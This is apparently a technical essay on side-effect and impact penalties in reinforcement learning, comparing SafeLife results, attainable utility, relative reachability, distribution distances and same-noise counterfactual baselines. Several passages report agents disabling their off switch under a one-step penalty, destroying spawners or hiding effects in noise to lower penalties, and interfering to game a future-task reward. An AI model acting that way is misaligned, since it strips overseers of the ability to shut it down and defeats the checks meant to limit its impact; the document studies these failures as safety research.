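Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* tried a range of weights for side effect penalties on the leaderboard tasks. On prune-spawn, differences between small weights hardly mattered. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell only after performance was lost. No weight in between produced an agent that was both useful and safe. On append-spawn, every agent scored worse than a dummy agent that does nothing.

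The navigation results differ somewhat from those of 2019. Larger penalty weights now tended to reduce the damage, but it was still substantial, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones. The leaderboard measures damage to green cells, so these scores don't show whether the agents destroyed spawners. The Partnership on AI page warns that an agent may destroy them to make its environment less noisy.

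Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried to keep the side-effect penalty out of the task reward. They trained a second agent only to avoid side effects, and penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the second agent's. The second agent can learn on a static board, where the agent causes every change, so background noise doesn't enter its training. It can then guide the main agent on a changing board.

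Miret and colleagues found that their method matched the ordinary penalty on both performance and side effects. Matching it is a modest result on the changing boards if the ordinary penalty works as badly there as it did in 2019. They also tested each agent repeatedly on a fixed set of levels and kept its best version, which favors versions that got lucky on those levels.

### Attainable utility with and without spawners

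Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had much better results with attainable utility, the measure based on how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their main experiment used only one other goal, generated automatically. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the reward for that goal. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to predict how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action.

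The agent then trains on its real task. The penalty for an action is the absolute difference between the second network's prediction for that action and its prediction for doing nothing, times a weight that rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the trained agents with unpenalized PPO agents. The side effect score again counts only green cells.

| Task | Spawners | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
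|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | no | higher | 28% |
| prune-still-easy | no | about the same | about 75% |
| append-still | no | lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | yes | 111% | 39% |

The penalty worked better on the random task than on two of the three static ones, probably because it compares predictions instead of outcomes. Each prediction estimates an average over possible futures, so chance events in a single step don't affect the comparison. The penalty for doing nothing is exactly zero, with or without spawners. The predictions can still be wrong, but the second network stops changing once the penalty begins, so its error for a given state and action stays the same.

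Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a version of the starting-state penalty. On append-still and prune-still-easy, these agents caused fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agents but earned less reward. On append-spawn, they wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. This confirms that the starting-state penalty does badly around spawners. But the two penalties differ in their baseline, in what they measure and in whether they average over random outcomes, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the results.

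The append-spawn result also calls for some caution. All agents trained for two million steps on static levels before they encountered a spawner, and the attainable-utility agents already had the penalty during those steps. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, so we don't know how sensitive the method is to its settings in a random world. They tested the agents on the same small sets of levels used for training. The score leaves out yellow cells, so a low score doesn't rule out damage to the spawners.

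The number of runs was also small. According to the appendix of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the averages for each task come from 18 training runs on four sets of levels, and performance seemed to depend on which set the agent got. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, noted large overlaps between the methods' results and found the side effect score hard to interpret. The reviewer cited a figure of 46% for append-spawn, while the final paper has 39%.

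Later experiments have done little to settle these questions. Burden and colleagues used SafeLife in 2021 to study how side effects change with more training, but only on append-still. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. Their penalty compares a set of overseers' scores for a proposed action and a cautious default, so it doesn't depend on a random outcome either.

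### What the relative reachability experiments couldn't test

The 2018 experiments on relative reachability offer almost no evidence about noise, because the code relied on two shortcuts that work only in a deterministic world. Krakovna and colleagues define reachability with probabilities, but their program estimated it from the moves the agent had already made. Whenever the agent went from one state to another, the program recorded the second state as reachable from the first.

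Suppose a robot throws a ball at a high shelf. The ball lands on the shelf 10% of the time and otherwise rolls out of reach for good. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the true reachability of "ball on the shelf" is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. After one lucky throw, the program would record it as 0.99. If the robot then gave the ball away, the penalty for losing that option would be ten times as large as it should be.

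The other shortcut was in the rollouts, where the program used a function that takes a state and returns the one state that follows if the agent does nothing. In a random world many states can follow, so the program would have to average over or sample from them.

This shortcut is why the stepwise results are missing for Survival Incentive, the only test world that was not deterministic. In that world, an off switch can end the episode before the agent reaches its goal, but the agent can disable it. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The missing results would have shown whether an agent trained with the recommended baseline and relative reachability would let people turn it off. Because the other worlds were deterministic, repeating each experiment 20 times showed how much chance during learning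 affected the results, but not how randomness in the environment would affect them.

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that existing impact measures aren't ready for uncertain or chaotic environments, partly because errors accumulate over a rollout. They ran no experiments. Their objection to rollouts applies to relative reachability, but less to the SafeLife version of attainable utility, which learns to predict values instead of simulating rollouts.

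Better estimates of the probabilities wouldn't be enough to make relative reachability work around spawners. A patch of 100 squares that are each alive or dead has about $10^{30}$ possible patterns, so the agent practically never sees the same board twice. *SafeLife 1.0* mentions this as a particular problem for reachability measures. A program also can't store the reachability of each pair of states, because there are about $10^{60}$ pairs.

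The penalty also stops working. Suppose a vase stands next to such a patch. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. But each of those states also includes one exact pattern of the patch, so the agent had almost no chance of reaching it soon anyway. With discounting, breaking the vase only lowers each state's reachability from nearly zero to zero, so the agent gets almost no penalty. Without discounting, the exact measure could still register the loss if the patch eventually goes through all its patterns, but no program could observe them all.

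This happened on a small scale in the sushi world, where one of the penalties depended only on how hard it was to return to the starting state. The moving belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1 and didn't affect the agent's choices.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest calculating reachability for a set of representative states instead of all states. A designer could, for example, treat all boards with an intact vase as one state and ignore the yellow cells. That would restore the penalty for breaking the vase, but the designer would first have to decide that vases matter and yellow cells don't. Impact penalties were meant to spare designers from having to list what matters.

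## Comparing averages or whole distributions instead of single outcomes

Designers can avoid the noise floor of a sampled penalty by comparing averages or whole distributions instead of single outcomes. An expectation-based penalty measures the difference between the average outcomes with and without the agent's action. A distribution-based penalty measures the distance between the full probability distributions of those outcomes. Either penalty is exactly zero for an action that changes nothing, as long as it is computed from the true averages or distributions. Usually the program has to estimate them, which reintroduces part of the noise floor.

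### The attainable-utility penalty

The attainable-utility penalty of Turner and colleagues is expectation-based. The designer chooses $N$ auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For goal $i$, the action value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's full reward are

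$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, like $\beta$ earlier. The denominator turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Without it, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty. In their small test worlds, Turner and colleagues used 30 goals that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Five such goals were enough in one world.

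Suppose the delivery robot's only auxiliary goal gives one point for every car that crosses the junction in the next hour. Doing nothing has a value of 100 and turning back one driver has a value of 99, so the penalty is 1 before scaling and 0.01 after. The count still varies by about 10 cars from hour to hour, but each $Q$ already averages over that variation.

As with the simulated runs, the averaging has to come before the absolute value. The table gives three possible orders for the junction.

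| What the program computes | No effect | 1 car fewer | 10 cars fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from one outcome to one baseline outcome | 11.28 | 11.31 | 13.99 |
| Average distance from one outcome to the average baseline | 7.98 | 8.02 | 11.67 |
| Distance between the two averages | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Not all published definitions average over possible outcomes before comparing them. Krakovna and colleagues restated attainable utility as a comparison between the value of the state the agent reached and the value of the baseline state. This makes little difference in a deterministic world, but in a random one it brings the noise back, because each state is a single draw. Averaging the values over many possible states before subtracting them would fix this for both attainable utility and relative reachability.

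*low impact*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, considers the expected movement of all atoms relative to the average positions they would have had if the AI had done nothing. This measure is the second row. The page then considers a penalty proportional to the expected distance between outcomes, which is the first row if the two outcomes are independent draws.

In one example in *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) also take the average last. They describe the world by a long list of features and suggest, as one possible measure, the expected value of the largest difference in any feature. The floor grows with the length of the list, since the largest of many random differences is bigger than a typical one. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the floor for an idle agent is 1.13 standard deviations with one feature, about 4.9 with a thousand and about 8.8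 with a billion.

The attainable-utility formula compares only the next action, so it can miss delayed effects, just as the one-step comparison missed the falling vase. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent is choosing between 250 points and almost none. In their experiments, the agent with the one-step penalty disabled the switch at ordinary penalty weights, and the agent whose penalty compared values after several idle steps did not. In a random world, computing the multi-step penalty would need many rollouts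 per branch.

### Errors in learned values

An agent seldom knows the true action values. Suppose each learned value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $s$. For an action that changes nothing, the expected penalty per goal is then

$$E\left|\hat Q_i(s,a) - \hat Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right| = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

where the hats mark learned values. This is the earlier noise floor with the error of the estimate in place of the randomness of the world. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges to its true value, so the floor eventually disappears. But the proof assumes that the agent never stops exploring, and a real agent stops at some point.

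This floor is worse than the old one in one respect, because it favors passivity. Doing nothing is compared with itself, so its penalty stays at zero and only the other actions incur the floor. Turner and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.67, episodes of up to 20 steps and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the errors were 1% of a typical value, the floor would subtract about 0.15 points from a busy agent's score over 20 actions. With errors of 5%, it would subtract 0.76 points, which is most of what the agent can earn. Using more goals doesn't help, because the floor and the denominator both grow in proportion to the number of goals.

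The errors are probably not independent. Acting and doing nothing usually lead to similar futures, so a network that overestimates one will tend to overestimate the other. If the correlation is 0.9, the floor falls to 0.36 $s$.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests, as future work, learning the difference from inaction as a single quantity. In the off-switch example, a 1% error in a value of 250 is 2.5, more than the difference of 1 between the two actions. A 1% error in the difference itself would be only 0.01.

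The same paper has some evidence that learning errors matter. On a SafeLife task without spawners, the experimenters varied how many numbers the encoder used to summarize the board. With more numbers, the auxiliary goals were harder to learn, and for most settings the agents also caused more side effects. This was probably because the values were poorly learned, though the experiment didn't measure their errors.

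The language-model version by Overman and Bayati has the same weakness, since any inconsistency in the overseers' scores adds to the penalty.

### Which variables to compare

Attainable utility describes the world through what the agent could do in it. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe it through a very long list of variables, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all the variables count as the same world, however differently their atoms are arranged. Grouping worlds in this way is called coarse-graining. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, and $X$ means that the AI was switched on, the penalty is

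$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

The formula compares the probability of each combination of values with and without the AI. A probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 if something happens and 0 otherwise, so the formula again averages before taking the absolute value. An AI that changes no probabilities therefore scores zero. The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables.

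Taken literally, the formula gives very small numbers when many variables are random. Suppose the variables are the hourly counts at twenty independent junctions like the robot's. The most likely count at each has a probability of about 0.04, so no combination of counts has a probability above about $10^{-28}$. An AI that halved the traffic at all twenty junctions but left it equally random would have a measured impact no larger than that. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One option is to add up the differences over all combinations, and another is to compare each variable's average separately.

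They also propose comparing the expected values of many utility functions with and without the AI, and taking the largest difference. This is close to attainable utility, except that the utilities depend on how the world turns out rather than on what the agent could still achieve.

The list is long for safety, because an AI would have to disturb at least some of the variables to gain much power, and every added variable makes it harder to find a plan that disturbs none. The designer has to leave out anything tied too directly to the AI being on. For example, the list can include the whole county's electricity consumption, but not the AI's own, as long as the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the normal variation.

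Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Armstrong's against replacing the designer's list with all large-scale physical quantities. Suppose the AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years the planets will be in noticeably different places. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. People care more about human lives than about the positions of planets, but that weighting doesn't come from physics. *Low impact* likewise says that the choice of important variables depends on human values.

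The designer also has to choose whose goals to count. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, trained agents in a simulated kitchen where preparing food leaves traces of peanut. An agent that considered only its own future cooking took one extra step to clean up, but the next cook had an allergy and still couldn't use the kitchen. An agent that considered the next cook's expected reward took two extra steps and disinfected the kitchen.

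Their main formula adds the others' expected future reward to the agent's own, without an absolute value, so good and bad luck cancel and chance alone adds no penalty on average. But this also rewards the agent for improving others' prospects, and in another test the agent turned on the oven for the next cook. A second formula counts only losses relative to the starting state, so chance alone does add a penalty. If chance gives the final value a normal distribution around its starting level, with standard deviation $\sigma$, an idle agent loses about 0.4 $\sigma$ on average.

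### What averages miss

Suppose exactly 50 cars cross a junction every hour, and the robot changes this so that a coin flip decides whether 0 or 100 cross. The average is still 50, so a penalty for changing the average count is zero.

Adding variables can fix this. If the list includes whether at least 80 cars crossed, the average of that variable rises from 0 to 0.5. Adding the squared count also works, since its average rises from 2,500 to 5,000. Another fix is Armstrong and Levinstein's expected-utility formula, which also compares expectations given further facts about the world. If the robot lets 100 cars through on rainy days and none on dry days, and it rains half the time, the overall average doesn't change. But given that it is raining, the expected count rises from 50 to 100. This works only if the designer includes the weather among the facts, and it wouldn't help if the robot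 decided by tossing its own coin.

Averages of separate variables also miss changes in how the variables are correlated. Suppose two roads lead to a hospital and each is blocked on 10% of days, independently of the other. Both are blocked on 1% of days. If the robot's deliveries make the blockages fall on the same days, nobody can reach the hospital on 10% of days, but each road is blocked as often as before. Even comparing the full distribution for each road would show no change. The designer has to add a variable for both roads being blocked, or compare the joint distribution.

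### Distances between distributions

If adding more functions of the outcome catches more changes, the natural extreme is to use every function in some large class and take the biggest difference in averages. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study distances of this form:

$$D_{\mathcal F}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \left|E_P[f] - E_Q[f]\right|$$

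Here $P$ is the distribution of outcomes with the action, $Q$ is the distribution without it, and the supremum is the largest value over all functions $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$. The choice of $\mathcal F$ determines the distance.

If $\mathcal F$ contains every function that changes by at most one unit when the outcome changes by one unit, the result is the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance that SafeLife uses. A coupling is a rule that pairs the random outcomes of one process with those of another. Equivalently, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average gap between paired outcomes that any coupling can achieve. A sampled penalty uses the independent coupling, which is why it is 11.28 for two identical distributions even though their Wasserstein distance is zero.

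If $\mathcal F$ contains every yes-or-no question about the outcome, the result is the total variation distance (*A Class of Dimension-free Metrics for the Convergence of Empirical Measures*, 2021), which is the largest change in the probability of any event.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a different form. It is the average, over outcomes with the action, of the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome is with the action than without it. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\delta$, the three are

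$$W = \delta, \qquad TV = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1, \qquad KL = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For the robot that turns back one driver an hour, these come to 1, about 0.04 and 0.005. The table also includes a much busier junction, a larger effect and the coin flip.

| Measure | 1 car fewer, $\sigma = 10$ | 1 car fewer, $\sigma = 100$ | 50 cars fewer, $\sigma = 10$ | Certain 50 becomes 0 or 100 |
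|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 12.5 | infinite |

All three distances detect the coin flip. The Wasserstein distance is measured in cars, so a penalty weight of one point per car keeps its meaning. But computing it requires a distance between outcomes, and for complicated states the designer has to choose that distance, which raises the same encoding problems as before.

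Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence need no such choice, but they ignore how far the outcome moved. If exactly 50 cars cross every hour and the robot makes it exactly 51, total variation is at its maximum of 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein reject the divergence for this reason. A world in which the AI was switched on always differs from one in which it wasn't, if only because the AI is running, so the divergence between the two would be infinite whatever the AI did.

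### Impact or detectability

Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measure how easily an observer could detect the action. If an observer sees one hour's count and has to guess whether the robot was working, with even odds beforehand, the best strategy is right with probability $(1 + TV)/2$, which here is 52%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence from each count. Here it is 0.005 an hour, so an observer who knows both distributions needs about 460 hours for the average evidence to reach ten to one. At the busier junction the effect is the same size, but the observer needs about 46,000 hours.

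Whether a penalty should shrink in this way depends on what the designer means by impact. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that something undetectable has had little impact. If nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether a particular person lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably didn't change much. Under one of their proposals, an AI's impact is larger when an ideal observer would need less data about the future to tell whether the AI had been switched on.

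The weakness of this view is that harm can be hard to detect. One extra death a day matters as much in a large city, where the daily number varies widely, as in a village. *low impact* raises a similar worry about counting only foreseeable effects, since that might make it acceptable to release poisons as long as nobody knows who will be hurt.

A penalty on detectability also rewards an agent for making its surroundings noisier. Suppose the robot turns back ten drivers an hour. With a standard deviation of 10, the Kullback–Leibler penalty is 0.5 an hour. If the robot first does something that permanently doubles the standard deviation, it incurs a one-time penalty of about 0.81. The stepwise inaction baseline then includes the extra noise, so the hourly penalty falls to 0.125, and the robot's total penalty is lower after three hours than if it had left the noise alone. The sampled penalty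 instead rewarded the robot for blocking the junction to remove the noise. The Wasserstein distance gives neither incentive here, because it stays at 10 for any standard deviation.

### Estimating a distance from samples

These figures apply when the program has both exact distributions. Usually it has only some simulated outcomes from each, and two finite samples differ even if they come from the same distribution.

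To calculate the Wasserstein distance between two equal-sized samples of a single variable, the program sorts both samples, pairs their values in order, and averages the absolute differences. With 100 runs per arm at the junction, an idle robot scores about 1.8 on this measure, compared with 1.13 for the difference in averages. Both scores shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

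The problem gets much worse with many variables. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) discusses the version of the distance that squares the gaps. Its estimate is too high on average, and with $d \ge 5$ variables the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of runs. At that rate, halving the error takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many runs, which is 32 times as many for 10 variables, about a thousand times for 20, and about $10^{15}$ times for 100. No estimator does better in general without further assumptions about the distributions.

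One solution is to calculate the distance separately for each variable, but this misses changes like the one at the hospital. Papp and Sherlock mention a compromise that uses slices. The program projects all the outcomes onto a line, calculates the distance along it, and averages over many lines in different directions. This gives a somewhat different distance, but its error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of variables.

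Papp and Sherlock's remedy is to subtract a floor estimated from the baseline. The program draws one set of outcomes with the action and two independent sets without it. It then takes the squared distance between the action set and one baseline set, and subtracts the squared distance between the two baseline sets. With one run in each set, the average result at the junction is 201 − 200 = 1, which is the true squared distance. Papp and Sherlock show that the correction is exact on average whenever the action only shifts the mean. If the action also spreads the outcomes out, in a sense they define precisely, the corrected estimate is on average too high or exactly right, and if it narrows them, too low or exactly right.

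Squaring the distances matters because subtracting the ordinary distances, with one run in each set, gives 11.31 − 11.28 = 0.03, far below the true distance of 1. Papp and Sherlock prove that the unsquared version never overstates the distance on average, but it would give the robot almost no penalty for turning back drivers.

Total variation is even harder to estimate from samples. If the outcomes are continuous, two samples almost never share a value, so their total variation distance is 1 however many runs there are. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note this failure and give lower bounds that a program can estimate instead. The designer can also sort the outcomes into bins, but with ten equally likely bins and 100 runs per arm, an idle robot still scores about 0.17, four times the true value of 0.04 for the working robot. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a further problem, because its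 estimate is infinite if any bin contains outcomes from the action sample but none from the baseline sample.

### Distances that subtract the floor

Two other distances have the subtraction in their definition. The energy distance is

$$2E|X - Y| - E|X - X'| - E|Y - Y'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent outcomes with the action, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent outcomes without it. The first term is twice the expected sampled penalty, and the other two are the noise floors of the two distributions. If the action changes nothing, everything cancels. If it changes the distribution at all, the result is positive, which includes the coin flip, with an energy distance of 50.

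A program estimates each term by averaging over all pairs of different runs, so it needs at least two runs in each arm. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size. For an idle robot it will often be slightly negative, and the designer has to keep these negative values, because replacing them with zero would again give the idle robot a positive penalty on average.

The maximum mean discrepancy has the same form when squared, with a similarity score in place of distance:

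$$E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2E[k(X,Y)]$$

Here $k$ is a kernel, a function that is large for similar outcomes and small for different ones. In the family that Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe, the discrepancy is the largest difference in averages over a class of functions that the kernel defines, typically smooth ones. They show that its estimate can be computed directly, whereas the Wasserstein distance generally requires solving an optimization problem. With a bounded kernel, the sampling error doesn't grow with the number of variables.

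The effect the designer is looking for may still shrink when the program compares many variables together. Suppose the program tracks 100 independent junctions and the robot turns back one driver an hour at one of them. The energy distance is 0.056 if the program uses only that junction's count, but about 0.007 if it compares all 100 counts together. The other 99 junctions add distance between any two outcomes, which makes the robot's contribution harder to detect.

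Subtracting the floor doesn't restore a fixed penalty per car either. Turning back one driver gives an energy distance of 0.056, and turning back ten gives 5.4, almost a hundred times as much. For small effects, the energy distance is proportional to the square of the effect and inversely proportional to the noise, so turning back one driver at the busier junction gives only 0.006. The energy distance therefore shares some of the weakness of the detectability measures.

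### Choosing a comparison

For most penalties, the difference in averages is the best starting point. It makes the penalty proportional to the effect, needs fewer runs than the alternatives, and can use learned action values where no simulator exists. The designer can cover particular risks by adding yes-or-no variables, such as whether the junction was completely blocked. This takes much less computation than comparing whole distributions, but it protects only against risks the designer thought of.

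The Wasserstein distance is worth the extra runs when the designer cares about spread in general and can keep the number of variables small. It also discourages the agent from removing natural variation. If the robot directed traffic so that exactly 100 cars crossed every hour, the difference in averages would be zero, but the Wasserstein distance would be 7.98 in the first hour of doing so. This penalty is useful if the variation is part of what the designer wants to protect, as with SafeLife's spawners, but not if the designer would welcome less variation.

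The energy distance and the maximum mean discrepancy are probably more useful for checking an agent than for setting its penalty. They can detect a change in a joint distribution that nobody thought to look for, and their estimates average zero when the distribution hasn't changed. If a check finds a change, the designer can add the affected variable to a penalty on averages, which grows by a fixed amount for each unit of change.

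Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are hard to justify as penalties because both depend more on the noise than on the harm. In a chaotic simulator, total variation can be at its maximum after any action. These measures suit a designer who wants the agent to leave no detectable trace, but that designer has to accept that the agent may achieve this by hiding its effects in noise.

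## Holding chance fixed: what would have happened this time

Averages and distributions describe what happens over many runs, but a designer may care about what the agent changed in one run. A same-noise comparison measures this by changing only the agent's action and keeping every chance event the same.

Krakovna and colleagues argue for this comparison in an appendix to their 2020 paper, using the example of a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the human when the vase is going to break, and it should not break the vase itself when the human would have left it intact. They therefore want the baseline to be what would have happened on that occasion, not an average over all possible outcomes. In a simulator, the designer can run the baseline with the same random seed, the number that fixes all the program's random draws.

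Their objection doesn't apply to every use of averages. If the program compares each actual outcome with the average baseline (a vase that is 10% broken), an idle agent has an expected penalty of 0.18, and stopping the human lowers it to 0.10, so the agent has a reason to interfere. But if the program averages both sides before comparing them, the idle agent's penalty is zero and stopping the human has a penalty of 0.10, as it should. A same-noise comparison gives the same two numbers. It differs from averaging both sides only when the agent moves damage from one occasion to another.

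| What the agent does | One independent baseline outcome | Difference in averages | Same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the human | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Stops the human, then breaks the vase on a random 10% of occasions | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Stops the human, then breaks the vase exactly when the human would have | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the vase breaks as often as before, so even comparing full distributions shows no change. But in 9% of cases the agent breaks a vase that would have survived, and in another 9% it saves one that would have broken. The fourth row shows a weakness of the same-noise comparison. The agent causes every break, but its penalty is zero because the vase would have broken anyway. A designer who wants to penalize this has to compare how the vase broke as well as whether it did.

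Krakovna and colleagues refine their definition of interference to hold chance fixed. The agent has an incentive to interfere if, for a given random seed, some policy earns more from the impact term alone than the baseline policy does. They add that it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulator, since the real world has no seed to replay.

### Luck in the future-task reward

The main method in the same paper shows what goes wrong without a shared seed. Instead of penalizing changes, it rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. The program picks a random goal state and imagines two agents heading for it. One starts from the actual state and the other, the reference agent, from the state that the baseline policy would have reached. The program pays the reward only when both have arrived. If they need $N$ and $N'$ steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step, the value of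 the goal is

$$V = E\left[\gamma^{\max(N,\,N')}\right]$$

In a deterministic world, the agent gets the full value if it is at least as close to the goal as the reference agent, and nothing extra for being closer. It therefore can't gain by making the goal easier to reach than it would have been by default. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy in such a world earns more of this reward than the baseline policy.

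In a random world, their algorithm draws the two agents' luck independently. Suppose the agent has done nothing, so both imagined agents start from the same state, and the goal is one or three steps away at even odds. With a discount of 0.9 and shared luck, the value is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9^3 = 0.8145$$

With independent luck, both agents need only one step a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one of them needs three:

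$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.7718$$

The agent has lost about 5% of the value without changing anything, and it can recover the loss by interfering. Suppose the goal is to fetch a cup, and the distance depends on where a colleague will put it down. If the agent takes the cup and keeps it one step away, $N$ is always 1, so the maximum is always $N'$ and the value returns to 0.8145. With shared luck, the idle agent already has 0.8145, so taking the cup gains it nothing.

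Using the same random seed for the agent and the baseline also repairs the proof. For any seed, $\max(N, N')$ is at least $N'$, and an agent that follows the baseline policy makes the two equal, so no other policy can do better. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that Krakovna and colleagues' approach works only in deterministic environments. The cup example suggests the reviewer was right about the version with independent draws.

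### Structural causal models

The usual mathematical tool for asking what would have happened is the structural causal model, in which each outcome is a fixed function of its causes and some noise. For an agent in an environment, this is the earlier formula $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$, where the noise $u_t$ contains all the randomness. Once we know $u_t$, we know which state each possible action would have led to.

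Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used such models to check a learned treatment policy for sepsis. For each simulated patient who had died, they wanted to know whether the model predicted survival under the new policy, so that a doctor could look at the case and judge whether this was plausible. The calculation has three steps:

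1. Work out which values of the noise are consistent with what actually happened.
2. Replace the action with the alternative.
3. Run the function again with the noise from step 1.

Suppose the hourly count at the junction is 100 cars plus noise without the delivery robot, and 99 plus the same noise with it. If 107 cars cross while the robot is working, the noise was +8, so 108 would have crossed without it. The robot's impact is exactly one car, and a single hour of data is enough to calculate it, with no noise floor. An idle robot scores zero whatever function maps state, action and noise to a result, because the same inputs always give the same result.

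In a simulator, the program can skip step 1 because it already has the noise. Anywhere else, the designer needs both the noise and the function, and the function is harder to get.

### Why data don't settle the answer

Many functions give the same probabilities for every action but differ on what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose the vase breaks 10% of the time if the agent does nothing, and also 10% of the time if it moves the vase to another shelf. Let $q$ be the probability that the vase would break whichever shelf it was on. The probability that moving the vase changes the outcome is then $0.2 - 2q$. If the same clumsy visitors would break it on both shelves, $q$ is 0.1 and moving it never changes the outcome. If the two risks are independent, $q$ is 0.01 and moving it changes the outcome 18% of the time. If no visitor would break it on both shelves, $q$ is zero and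 moving it changes the outcome 20% of the time.

An experimenter could watch a million visits with the vase on each shelf and learn both rates almost exactly. But each visit happens with the vase on only one shelf, so the data contain nothing about $q$. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give limits that amount to the following. If the rates are $p_0$ without the action and $p_1$ with it, the probability $D$ that the outcomes differ satisfies

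$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(p_0 + p_1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1)$$

The lower limit is the difference in averages or, for counts, the Wasserstein distance. A penalty on averages or distributions therefore never penalizes the agent for more change than can be proved from the data. If an action doesn't change the distribution of traffic at the junction, the expected same-noise gap could be anything from 0 to about 16 cars, and independent draws give 11.28.

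Using a simulator doesn't fully avoid the problem, since a simulator contains one particular function, which its programmer may have chosen for convenience. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, one action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Programs commonly divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths, draw a random number, and select the state whose segment contains it. Suppose the first action led to state 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random number gives state 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives state 4. Both programs produce the same probabilities for each action, so no test of their outputs under either action could distinguish them.

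Observing more about each occasion can narrow the range. Suppose half of all visitors bring children. On the old shelf, the vase breaks on 20% of visits with children and never otherwise. On the new shelf, it breaks on 20% of visits without children and never otherwise. Both overall rates are still 10%, but now we know moving the vase changes the outcome on exactly 20% of visits. Such cases are unusual because, in each group, the outcome must be certain on at least one of the shelves.

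Each value of the noise amounts to a list of where every action would lead from every state, and an environment with ten states and four actions has $10^{40}$ such lists. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for the exact upper and lower limits on a counterfactual probability without going through the lists. The limits were on average 0.10 apart in one version of a small grid world and 0.65 apart in a noisier version. A same-noise comparison is therefore less certain in noisier environments, which are where a designer most needs it.

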